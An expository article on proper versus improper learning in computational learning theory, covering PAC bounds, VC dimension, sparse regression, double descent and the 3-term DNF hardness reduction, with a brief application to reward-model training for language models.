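# Proper and Improper Learning: When Restricting the Hypothesis Space Helps

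## Hypothesis classes and the difference between proper and improper learning

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples, how many examples it needs and how much computing time it needs. Most results start from a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, and assume that the true rule is in that set or close to one of its members. A proper learner always outputs a rule from the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output a rule from outside it.

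Learning can take much more computation, and sometimes more data, when the answer must come from inside the class, which is why theorists have studied the distinction since the 1980s. It has recently also been applied to adapting language models to human preferences. Developers often do this in two stages, using a separate model that scores responses, although simpler one-stage methods exist. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that the two-stage method does better because it amounts to proper learning. Evaluating that argument requires precise definitions of the terms.

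### Examples, error and the PAC criterion

Suppose a laboratory test returns a number between 0 and 1, and a patient has some illness exactly when the number is above an unknown cutoff. An example pairs an instance (the test result) with its label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). The instances come independently from an unknown probability distribution D. The true rule, or target, outputs 1 above the cutoff and 0 elsewhere. A hypothesis is any function from instances to labels that a learner might offer as its guess at the target. The hypothesis class here is the set of all cutoff rules, one for each position of the cutoff. This is a standard illustration, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) also opens with it.

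The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh instance from D. A learner cannot compute this error because it has access to neither D nor the target, but it can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the training examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest training error in a class. For cutoff rules, ERM puts the cutoff somewhere between the highest healthy result and the lowest ill one.

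A sample may contain no points near the true cutoff, so no algorithm can guarantee a small error every time. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a weaker guarantee. In its modern form, the learner is given two small numbers, ε and δ, and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis with error at most ε. This is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The guarantee must hold for every distribution D and every target in the class. Valiant used a single parameter for both numbers and remarked that two would be more precise. His original definition also required the running time to grow only polynomially.

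Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some algorithm can meet the criterion. For cutoff rules, a short argument gives an upper bound. ERM has an error above ε only if no example falls in the stretch of probability ε just above the true cutoff, or none falls in the matching stretch just below it. With n examples, each stretch is empty with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance of failure is therefore at most 2e^(−εn), and (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough to keep it at or below δ. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, that is 106 examples.

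Richer classes generally need more examples, and the usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Cutoff rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points ill and the higher one healthy. Intervals (ill inside some range, healthy outside it) have VC dimension 2 because they shatter two points but not three, since no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. The class of all functions shatters every finite set of test results, so its VC dimension is infinite.

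So far the target has been a cutoff rule. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, call a problem realizable if some member of the class has zero error. If the illness goes with very low results as well as very high ones, every cutoff rule makes mistakes, and the problem is misspecified. Every member's error may then exceed ε, so the learner needs a different goal. The usual one is agnostic learning, in which the learner must come within ε of the error of the best member.

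Realizability depends on the class and the data, whereas properness depends on the class and the algorithm. The blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* rightly treats them as separate properties. They interact in one way. In a realizable problem, the class always contains a perfect hypothesis, but in a misspecified problem, a hypothesis outside the class may have lower error than every member.

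### The exact definition

In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) call a learning algorithm proper for a class C if it returns a classifier in C for every possible data set, and improper otherwise.

Whether an algorithm is proper depends on the class C. Every algorithm, for example, is proper for the class of all functions. A proper algorithm must return a classifier in C for every possible data set, so an algorithm that returns one outside C for even a single data set is improper. Only the returned classifier matters, so a proper algorithm can use functions outside C in its intermediate steps.

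Bousquet and colleagues then define two sample complexities. The first, written here as m(ε, δ), is the smallest number of examples with which some learning algorithm meets the PAC criterion for every distribution and every target in C. The second, m_prop(ε, δ), is the smallest number with which some proper learning algorithm does so. The difference between them is the number of extra examples needed when the algorithm must be proper.

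### Three sets under one name

The term "hypothesis space" can refer to any of three sets: the hypothesis class in the strict sense, which is assumed to contain the target function; the search set, which contains the functions the algorithm considers; and the output set, which contains the functions it may return. In ERM over the hypothesis class, all three sets are the same, which is probably why people rarely notice the confusion.

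Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, pulled the output set away from the hypothesis class. They say that a class F is learnable by a class G if an efficient algorithm exists which, for every target in F, returns a sufficiently accurate program from G. Their main example uses logical formulas over variables that are each true or false. A k-term-DNF formula is an "or" of at most k terms, where each term is an "and" of variables or their negations. With k = 2, one such formula is

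(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4).

A k-CNF formula is an "and" of any number of clauses, each of which is an "or" of at most k variables or their negations. Pitt and Valiant prove that k-term-DNF is learnable by k-CNF. Their algorithm searches the k-CNF formulas and outputs one of them, although the target is a k-term-DNF formula.

They also consider outputs narrower than the class. For data from a long DNF formula, one might settle for a single term as a rule of thumb, one that accepts half of the positive examples and almost none of the negative ones. A single term is itself a DNF formula, so a learner that returns only single terms is proper for DNF. But it can almost never return the target, so properness alone does not show that a learner is searching a sensible set of hypotheses.

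The set an algorithm searches can also differ from the set its outputs come from. An algorithm that returns the majority vote of several members of C searches inside C but may output a hypothesis outside it. An algorithm can also search outside C and return a member of C, as a result of Wang and Dughmi shows. They study learners that can ask for the label of any point they choose, and show that improper learners have essentially no advantage in this setting when the problem is realizable and has finite VC dimension. The argument, stated a little more carefully than in their appendix, is as follows. A proper learner draws m unlabelled points, enough that any two members of C which agree on all m have at most an ε chance of disagreeing on a fresh instance. It then runs the improper learner as though D were the uniform distribution over those m points, until the error falls below 1/m. Because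 the points are equally likely, an error below 1/m means that all m labels are correct. The proper learner then discards the improper learner's hypothesis and returns any member of C that fits the labels. At least one exists, because the target fits them.

If the learner's error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, this takes only about log m queries, so the combined procedure keeps the fast rate. The procedure is proper, although the learner it uses may choose hypotheses outside C. Wang and Dughmi count queries, not computation time, and finding a member of C that fits the labels could still take a long time.

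### Hard cases for the definition

Majority votes do not always leave the class. Take three cutoff rules and let them vote. The result is again a cutoff rule, with the middle one of the three cutoffs. Now take three intervals: from 0 to 0.2, from 0.8 to 1, and from 0 to 1. Points near either end get two votes out of three and points in the middle get one, so the majority calls both ends ill and the middle healthy, which no single interval can do. A method that returns majority votes of an odd number of members is therefore proper for cutoff rules and improper for intervals. (The learner that Hanneke proved optimal in its use of examples returns a majority vote, Bousquet and colleagues note, and is improper for that reason.)

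Nearest neighbours is harder to classify because it is defined without reference to any hypothesis class. It gives each new instance the label of the closest training example. If the target is a cutoff rule and the labels are clean, all the healthy results lie below all the ill ones, and nearest neighbours returns a cutoff rule with the cutoff halfway across the gap. But a proper learner must return a member of the class on every possible data set. On a sample with labels healthy, ill, healthy in ascending order, nearest neighbours returns a rule that is not a cutoff rule, so it is technically improper. One could make it proper by having it return an arbitrary cutoff rule whenever no cutoff rule fits the data, and its output in a realizable problem would stay the same. The impropriety is less of a technicality when there are two tests instead of one. If instances are points in a plane and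 the target is a straight line with the ill on one side, nearest neighbours typically draws a jagged boundary even on clean data.

Suppose next that a neural network with ten hidden units labels the data, and an engineer who does not know this trains a network with a thousand. The engineer's learner is improper for the class of functions that ten-unit networks compute, because ordinary training does not keep the result inside that class. It is proper for the class of thousand-unit networks, and the problem is still realizable, because a large network can copy a small one by giving the surplus units zero weight. In modern practice, engineers typically choose an architecture without specifying the class that the target comes from. Whether such training is proper or improper therefore depends on which class is chosen for the analysis, and that choice needs to be justified.

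Then there is the matter of notation. The two-term formula above computes exactly the same function as

(x1 or x3) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3) and (x2 or x4),

which is a 2-CNF formula. Are these one hypothesis or two? For Bousquet and colleagues a class contains functions, so they are one. For Pitt and Valiant a class contains programs, meaning written descriptions along with a way to evaluate them, so they are two.

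Every k-term-DNF formula can be rewritten as a k-CNF formula, but the reverse is not true in general. The 2-CNF formula (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and (x5 or x6) multiplies out to eight terms, and no shorter DNF formula computes the same function. A learner that returns arbitrary 2-CNF formulas is therefore improper for 2-term-DNF, whether the definition restricts the function or the way it is written. The lecture slides *Concept Learning* introduce proper PAC learning at this point, as a stronger requirement that such a learner does not meet. The choice of definition matters only for a learner whose answers compute two-term functions but are written as CNF. It doesn't affect how many examples the learner needs, since error depends only on the function, but it matters for running time because rewriting the answer as DNF may take extra computation.

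### Why the restriction cannot help the best learner

Improper learning allows a learner to return any hypothesis, including a member of the class, so every proper learner is also allowed. Since m(ε, δ) is a minimum over this larger set of algorithms, m(ε, δ) ≤ m_prop(ε, δ) for every class and every choice of ε and δ. The same argument applies to running time, because any fast proper algorithm is also available in the improper setting. Bousquet and colleagues define proper and improper algorithms as mutually exclusive, but this does not affect the inequality, because m(ε, δ) is a minimum over both kinds.

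Pitt and Valiant drew the same conclusion for their own definition: if F is learnable by G, and H contains G, then F is learnable by H. They also noted that enlarging F, the class of possible targets, makes the task harder because the learner has more possibilities to tell apart. So whether "restricting the hypothesis space" helps depends on which set shrinks. Ruling out possible targets can only help, because it gives the learner information about the world. Restricting the answers the learner may give adds no information, so it can't help and may make learning harder.

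Someone may want to restrict the answer to the class for reasons unrelated to learning better. Valiant remarks that DNF expressions seem particularly easy for people to understand, and a doctor might insist on a rule of that form even if it were less accurate.

People often find that a smaller search space gives better results because they are comparing particular algorithms, most often ERM over one class with ERM over another. For example, ERM over cutoff rules needs at most 106 examples for the guarantee worked out earlier. The class of all functions from test results to labels, however, includes one that copies the training labels and gives the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is zero, so ERM over this class may return it, and if D is continuous, its true error is 100% however large the sample.

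However, that result reflects one badly chosen algorithm rather than a weakness of improper learning in general. A learner free to output any hypothesis, and with the same knowledge that the target is a cutoff rule, could have run ERM over cutoff rules. Anyone who credits a success to properness therefore needs to explain which two algorithms are being compared and why the less restricted one failed to use what was known about the target.

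### Where the words come from, and a second meaning of "improper"

Swamy and colleagues credit both proper and improper learning to Valiant's 1984 paper, while Wang and Dughmi credit improper learning to Pitt and Valiant. The definitions support Wang and Dughmi. Valiant's definition of "learnable" requires the learner to return a program from the same class X as the target, so it already includes the proper restriction, though it doesn't name it. Pitt and Valiant's definition of "learnable by" adds the freedom to answer from another class.

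Older terms for the same distinction refer to representation. Daniely and colleagues give "representation independent learning" as another name for improper learning. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes representation-dependent hardness results, which apply only to algorithms that must write their hypotheses in a particular form, from representation-independent ones, which apply regardless of the form.

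Swamy and colleagues also use "improper" in their own sense, which depends on their setting. A language model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They treat the model as a policy, a function from the text so far to a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A reward model is a function that maps a prompt and a complete response to a number, higher for a better response. Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the judge preferred. In the terms used so far, each pair is an instance and the preference is its label. A reward model can serve as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher score wins, and Swamy and colleagues point out that fitting one to preference data is ordinary logistic regression.

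One account describes improper learning as having to search a larger hypothesis class when a smaller one contains the target. This description concerns the set the learner searches, while the definition of Bousquet and colleagues concerns the learner's output. Under the usual definition, an improper learner may look outside the class and loses nothing by having that option. Under this account, it must search the larger set, which makes being improper a handicap.

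The two usages give opposite answers about which kind of learning is harder, so a reader who confuses them will find the paper's argument either trivial or impossible. It is neither when read as a claim about two algorithms, one of which fits preference data over a large set of policies while the other in effect fits the same data over a smaller set. The algorithm that searches the smaller set can do better, as ERM over cutoff rules did, and m(ε, δ) ≤ m_prop(ε, δ) still holds.

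## Why a smaller class can need fewer examples

ERM succeeded over cutoff rules but failed over all functions because a large class contains many wrong rules, some of which will fit a small sample by chance. How much a smaller class helps depends on how close its best rule is to the target, so the analysis starts by splitting the learner's error into two parts.

### Approximation error and estimation error

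The approximation error of a class is the error of its best member. The estimation error is how much worse the learner's hypothesis is than that best member, and the two add up to the learner's total error.

Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and patients are ill if the result is above 0.8 or below 0.1. The best rule with a single cutoff puts it at 0.8 and misses the low results, so the class of single-cutoff rules has an approximation error of 10% however much data the learner has. Rules with two cutoffs have an approximation error of zero, but the learner has to place both cutoffs using the same sample, so its estimation error will usually be larger.

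Enlarging a class never raises the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out an asymmetry between the two. Theorems bound the estimation error without any knowledge of the subject matter, whereas judging the approximation error takes some idea of what the target looks like. (For an improper learner in a misspecified problem, the estimation error can even be negative.)

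### The finite-class bound

Suppose a finite class H, with |H| members, contains the target. The learner returns any member that fits all n training examples. A member is bad if its error is above ε. A bad member gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

The learner can fail only if at least one bad member fits the whole sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad members, so the probability of failure is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

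n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, but for very large classes the logarithm is still large. Suppose the laboratory reports one of 1,000 possible values. Then there are 1,001 different cutoff rules, and the bound gives 231 examples for an error of 5% with 99% confidence. The class of all functions on those values has 2^1000 members, and for the same error and confidence the bound gives 13,956 examples.

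These figures are upper limits. The union bound gives a higher figure for cutoff rules than the 106 examples in the earlier argument because it counts two nearly identical cutoffs as separate chances to fail. But learning with all labellings allowed does require more examples. If the 1,000 values are equally likely and every labelling is possible, a learner can only guess the labels of values it has not seen, and half of its guesses will be wrong on average. For an average error of 5%, it must see about 90% of the values, which takes roughly 2,300 examples.

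### Sparse regression with 500 features

The same saving appears in regression, where the label is a number. Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, each with d = 500 features and a label that is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise with variance 1. Least squares, which is ERM with squared error, chooses the 500 weights that best fit the labels.

One way to measure the result is the in-sample error, the average squared difference between the fitted values and the noise-free values at the training instances. Least squares fits some of the noise along with the signal. If no feature is redundant, the squared differences sum to 500 on average, one unit of noise variance for each of the 500 coefficients. Dividing by the 1,000 examples gives an average in-sample error of d/n = 0.5.

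Now suppose only k = 5 of the features matter, but we don't know which five. A restricted learner could try every set of five features and keep the one that fits best. Its error is of the order of k·ln(d/k)/n, which is about 0.023. If the five features were known in advance, least squares on those alone would have an error of 5/1,000 = 0.005, so most of the 0.023 comes from having to search. There are about 255 billion sets of five features, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 26, close to k·ln(d/k) = 23. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the finite-class bound.

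The 0.5 is exact, but the 0.023 ignores constants. *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (Guo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) derives the constant for independent Gaussian features. The paper uses the squared error in the coefficients, which for such features equals the prediction error on fresh instances, excluding label noise. When the noise variance is 1, the best achievable worst-case error approaches 2k·ln(d/k)/n, or about 0.046 here. Least squares has an expected error of about 1.0 on fresh instances, higher than on the training instances, so the restricted search's error is still about 20 times smaller.

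Trying 255 billion sets is impractical, and exact sparse search is computationally hard in general. A common substitute is the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Guo and colleagues report that the Lasso reaches the same order of error if the features are not too close to being linearly dependent. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu found that efficient methods like this need slightly stronger assumptions about the features than exact search does (*Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, 2009). Foygel and Srebro give a weaker guarantee that doesn't need such assumptions, with prediction error of order k·ln(d)/n plus its square root (*Fast-rate and optimistic-rate error bounds for L1-regularized regression*, 2011). This is about 0.21 here, again ignoring constants, and they show that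 the guarantee is essentially the best possible.

The Lasso can return more than five nonzero coefficients, so it is improper for the class of five-feature functions. It still gets most of the benefit of the smaller class because its penalty favours sparse solutions.

### When the saving shrinks or reverses

A restriction like this helps only if the smaller class contains a good answer and data are scarce relative to the larger class. To see what happens when either condition fails, suppose the other 495 features do have small effects, which together contribute 0.1 to the variance of the noise-free values. A five-feature function omits them, so the restricted class has an approximation error of about 0.1. The table compares the approximate errors, again ignoring constants for sparse search.

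| Examples | Least squares, all 500 features | Sparse search, only five features matter | Sparse search, the rest contribute 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.123 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |

When only five features matter, the estimation error of sparse search is about 22 times smaller than that of least squares at every sample size, but the difference shrinks from 0.48 to less than 0.005 as examples are added, which few users would notice. When the other features matter slightly, sparse search is better up to about 4,800 examples and worse after that, because more data reduces the estimation error but not the error from omitting those features. If omitting them added 1 to the error instead of 0.1, least squares would already be better at 1,000 examples.

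### Networks that can fit random labels

Large neural networks are a serious counterexample to the suggestion above that a learner with a huge class needs a huge sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image data set with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well on new images.

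Training reached functions that fit random labels, so even the part of the class that training can reach is too rich for a bound based on its size to guarantee anything useful at that sample size. The finite-class bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, whatever the target in the class. A particular learner may need far fewer for a particular target, so class size alone doesn't determine how much data a learner needs.

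When thousands of functions fit the training data equally well, what matters is which of them the algorithm picks.

### Minimum-norm solutions and double descent

When many linear regression solutions fit the data exactly, the training algorithm can determine which one is learned. Suppose there is one training example, with features 2 and 1 and label 5. Any coefficients a and b with 2a + b = 5 fit it exactly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squares, here (2, 1). Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the training error, finds this solution if it starts from zero, because each step changes the coefficients in proportion to the example's features and so keeps them in the ratio 2 to 1.

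This preference arises without anyone specifying it, and it produces a curve called double descent, which surprised many researchers. As the number of features grows, the error on new data often falls at first, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

The sparse example shows this if we increase the number of features, d, by adding irrelevant ones while keeping n = 1,000 and the noise variance at 1. The five relevant features have coefficients of 1, and all features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Below the peak, the expected error on fresh instances is d/(n − d − 1). Above it, the minimum-norm solution has an expected error of 5(1 − n/d) + n/(d − n − 1), where the first term comes from lost signal and the second from fitted noise.

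| Features | Expected error on fresh instances |
|---|---|
| 5 (the relevant ones) | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.6 |
| 2,000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 |

Near 1,000 features there is little or no choice among exact fits, and reproducing the noise takes very large coefficients. With 2,000 features there are many exact fits, and the minimum-norm one has fairly moderate coefficients. But an error of 3.5 is still poor, since predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which treats minimum-norm regression as one of the cleanest solvable cases of double descent, warns that the curve does not mean larger models always generalise better. In this example the small class has an error hundreds of times lower than anything past the peak.

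This happens because the minimum-norm rule spreads weight over many features while the target uses only five. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson gives a linear example where extra features do help, because each is a noisy copy of the target and spreading the weight averages out the noise. More generally, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes minimum-norm fitting of noisy data as harmless only when the covariance of the features meets certain conditions. Less is known about neural networks. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have derived the double-descent curve rigorously for linear regression and similar models but still lack a complete theory.

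### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

A hard restriction removes functions from the class regardless of the data, while a soft preference keeps them all but favours some, so enough data can outweigh it. Wilson argues that soft preferences make hard restrictions unnecessary, and arguably undesirable.

Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient, which is larger for higher-degree terms. The fit is close to a straight line if the data lie on one, and can use the higher terms if they don't. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 on three problems, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every sample size. He also cites work on molecules in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as building the symmetry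 in, and similar preferences did much better than hard constraints when the symmetry was only approximate.

A small change to the finite-class bound explains how this can work. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, allow each hypothesis a share P(h)·δ of the failure probability instead of an equal share. If the learner returns the hypothesis with the most weight among those that fit the data, it needs at most

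(ln(1/P(target)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The number of hypotheses has dropped out, and the weight of the target has taken its place. Wilson uses a related bound that also covers hypotheses with some training error.

In the earlier test with 1,000 possible values, a learner can have a soft preference for cutoff rules by dividing half of its weight equally among the 1,001 cutoff rules and the other half equally among all 2^1000 functions. If the target is a cutoff rule, 245 examples are enough for this learner, 14 more than the 231 for a learner restricted to cutoff rules. If the target is some other function, the restricted learner may never find a good answer, while the weighted learner needs at most 13,969 examples. The weighted learner is improper for cutoff rules, but it returns a cutoff rule whenever one fits the sample.

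For neural networks, Wilson gives more weight to functions with short descriptions and measures description length by the size of the compressed network. He cites such a bound for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. It guarantees an error of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence. A bound based on the size of the class would guarantee nothing for this network.

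Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves the main question open. The bound holds for any choice of weights, so it gives no reason to weight short descriptions more heavily than long ones. If the cutoff rules in the example were replaced with 1,001 arbitrary functions, the mathematics would be unchanged, but a learner looking for a cutoff rule would gain nothing. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the world. The objection is right, but it undermines Wilson's advice less than it undermines his explanation of why networks succeed. A hard restriction also needs a good guess about the target, and a wrong guess does more damage.

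Some evidence suggests that the complexity of what a network has learned is related to how well it generalises. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how many extra bits it takes to encode the training labels when a network trained only on the earlier blocks predicts each block of labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this measure correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test performance. These are two similar image sets, and the correlation doesn't establish that complexity causes the gap.

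Researchers also disagree about where a network's preference comes from. The usual answer is gradient descent, but Wilson suggests that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so almost any method that fits the data would find one. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They analysed matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, with weights drawn at random until they fit the data. They proved that as the network gets wider, the result becomes no better than ignoring the data, but that with greater depth it can become perfect. Their result about width covers activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh.

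Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied the same kind of random choice for ReLU networks, a common type that their colleagues' proof does not cover. If a small network of width w and depth l explains the data, a randomly chosen network of width W and depth L that fits the data has an error of at most order w·l·W·L/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The larger network has roughly W²L weights, so this bound is about W/(w·l) times smaller than one based on counting weights. When W = 1,000, w = 10 and l = 3, that factor is about 33. The bound still grows in proportion to W, so a larger class can still require more examples.

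## Why finding an answer inside the class can take too much computation

The sample bounds so far don't include the time needed to find a rule that fits the data. The finite-class bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but the time to try every rule grows with the number itself, which was 255 billion sets of features in the regression example. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a survey by Rocco Servedio, gives an extreme case. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit of logic gates computes, but the algorithm that does so takes exponential time.

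A cleverer search sometimes avoids the problem. For example, a learner can fit a cutoff rule by sorting the test results. But for some classes there is strong evidence that every method of finding a good member is slow, even though a learner can quickly find an accurate answer outside the class.

### Three-term formulas and graph colouring

The standard example is the class of 3-term DNF formulas, each of which is an "or" of three terms. A term can include a variable, include its negation or leave it out, so n variables give 3^n possible terms and 27^n ways to choose three of them. For n = 30 that is about 10^43 formulas. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is (90 ln 3 + ln 20)/0.1, so about 1,000 examples are enough. But a computer that tried a billion formulas a second would need about 10^26 years to try them all.

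Pitt and Valiant showed that a much faster search is unlikely to exist. Their proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns a fast proper learner into a fast algorithm for another problem, graph 3-colouring, which researchers believe to be hard. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs. The question is whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

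Servedio's survey sketches the reduction, which uses one variable for each vertex. Each vertex becomes a positive example, with 0 at that vertex and 1 everywhere else. Each edge becomes a negative example, with 0 at both ends and 1 everywhere else. Some 3-term DNF formula fits all these examples exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring.

Take four vertices, with an edge between every pair except 1 and 4. The positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The negative examples are 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010 and 1100. One valid colouring makes vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. To turn it into a formula, write one term per colour, containing the variables of all the vertices that do not have that colour:

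(x2 and x3) or (x1 and x3 and x4) or (x1 and x2 and x4).

The positive example for vertex 1 has its only 0 at x1, which the red term leaves out, so the red term is true. The same reasoning works for the other vertices. A negative example has 0s at two vertices of different colours. For each term, at least one of those vertices lacks the term's colour, so its variable appears in the term and makes the term false.

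Conversely, a formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each vertex is coloured according to the first term that is true on its positive example. Suppose an edge joined two vertices, i and j, of the same colour. One term would then be true both on the example with a 0 only at i and on the example with a 0 only at j. These examples differ at i and j, so the term can't contain either variable. Both examples have 1s everywhere else, so the term contains no negations. It must therefore also be true on the example with 0s only at i and j. That is the edge's negative example, so the formula would not fit.

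Adding the missing edge between 1 and 4 makes all four vertices neighbours of one another, so three colours are no longer enough. The new edge adds the negative example 0110. The red term above wrongly accepts it, and by the argument just given, so does every other 3-term formula that fits the first nine examples.

We can test whether a graph has a 3-colouring by running a proper learner on random draws from the list of examples, each equally likely. With nine examples, a single mistake means an error of 1/9, so requiring an error of at most 0.1 rules out any mistakes. If the graph has a 3-colouring, the learner will probably return a formula that fits the whole list. If it has none, the learner must either return a formula that makes a mistake or fail to finish in the time allowed. Checking the output against the list shows which case holds.

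A proposed colouring is quick to check, which puts 3-colouring in NP, the set of yes-or-no problems with this property. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. RP is the set of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm can solve with no false "yes" answers and a limited chance of a false "no". A polynomial-time proper learner for 3-term DNF would solve 3-colouring in this way, so RP would equal NP. The hardness result therefore assumes that RP and NP differ, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Some assumption is unavoidable because, as Servedio points out, if P = NP, then for any reasonable class a fast algorithm could find a member that fits the data.

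The proof also assumes that the learner must handle every distribution, including one concentrated on a few chosen points, so it doesn't rule out a fast proper learner for data spread evenly over all inputs.

Allowing a few extra terms would not help much. The survey reports a later result about targets with only two terms. If RP ≠ NP, then for any fixed k, no polynomial-time learner that returns formulas with at most k terms can guarantee an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k. When k is 100, that accuracy is 51%, one percentage point better than random guessing.

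### Learning the same targets with clauses

Returning a 3-CNF formula instead works much better. As with the two-term formula earlier, T1 or T2 or T3 is equivalent to an "and" of clauses (u or v or w), with one clause for each way of choosing u from T1, v from T2 and w from T3. A learner can therefore treat each possible clause as a true-or-false feature and look for an "and" of these features.

Valiant's elimination algorithm starts with the "and" of all possible clauses and deletes every clause that is false on some positive training example. The target's own clauses are true on every positive example, so the algorithm never deletes them, and its final formula is false wherever the target is false. The deletions also make the formula true on every positive training example, so it fits the whole sample.

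On the four-vertex graph, the algorithm keeps the clauses that contain at least two variables without negation. The "and" of these clauses is true when at most one of the four values is 0. This formula fits both the nine examples from the graph that has a 3-colouring and the ten examples from the graph that has none. The output therefore gives no information about whether a colouring exists, so a fast improper learner does not contradict the hardness of 3-colouring.

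Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012), in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, use this example to show how extra data can replace computation. With 30 variables there are 60 literals (variables and their negations) and 60³ = 216,000 ways to fill the three places in a clause. A formula can include or omit each clause, so there are 2^216,000 possible formulas. At the same ε and δ as before, the finite-class bound for these formulas is about 1.5 million examples, compared with about 1,000 for 3-term DNF. Doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the 3-term DNF bound and multiplies the larger bound by eight. In return for the extra data, the algorithm needs to check a clause against an example at most about 3 × 10^11 times, which takes a few minutes at a billion checks a second.

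Both figures are upper bounds, and the larger one is loose. The count of 216,000 clauses includes the same clause several times with its literals in a different order, as well as clauses that are always true. Removing these leaves 34,280 clauses and lowers the bound to about 238,000 examples.

A better analysis could not bring it down to 1,000 if the target may be any "and" of three-literal clauses. Consider the 4,060 points with exactly three 0s. The clause (x1 or x2 or x3) is false on the point with 0s in the first three places and true on all the others, and each of the other points has a similar clause that is false only on it. Choosing which of these clauses to include can produce every possible labeling of the points, so the class has VC dimension at least 4,060. A class needs at least 2^d members to label d points in every possible way, so the VC dimension of 3-term DNF is at most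 142. Since the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, learning every formula in the clause class takes much more data than learning every 3-term DNF formula.

A lower bound for the clause class does not apply here, because the learner only has to handle targets that are 3-term DNF formulas. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether some other polynomial-time algorithm could learn them from about 1,000 examples. Proving a gap would require showing that every polynomial-time algorithm, whatever kind of hypothesis it returns, needs many more examples for some 3-term target. Counting functions cannot prove this, because the slow search succeeds with about 1,000 examples, so the proof would have to use an assumption about computation. Servedio writes that for k-term formulas with k fixed, the best known running time is still n^O(k), as it was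 in 1984, and that a method polynomial in both n and k remains conceivable.

### Trading data for computation

The same trade can arise whenever searching a larger class is easier, because extra data can make up for the higher estimation error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the trade with a curve that gives, for each number of examples, the shortest running time of any algorithm that reaches the required error. (Swamy and colleagues' argument about language models involves the reverse trade, in which extra computation makes up for scarce data.)

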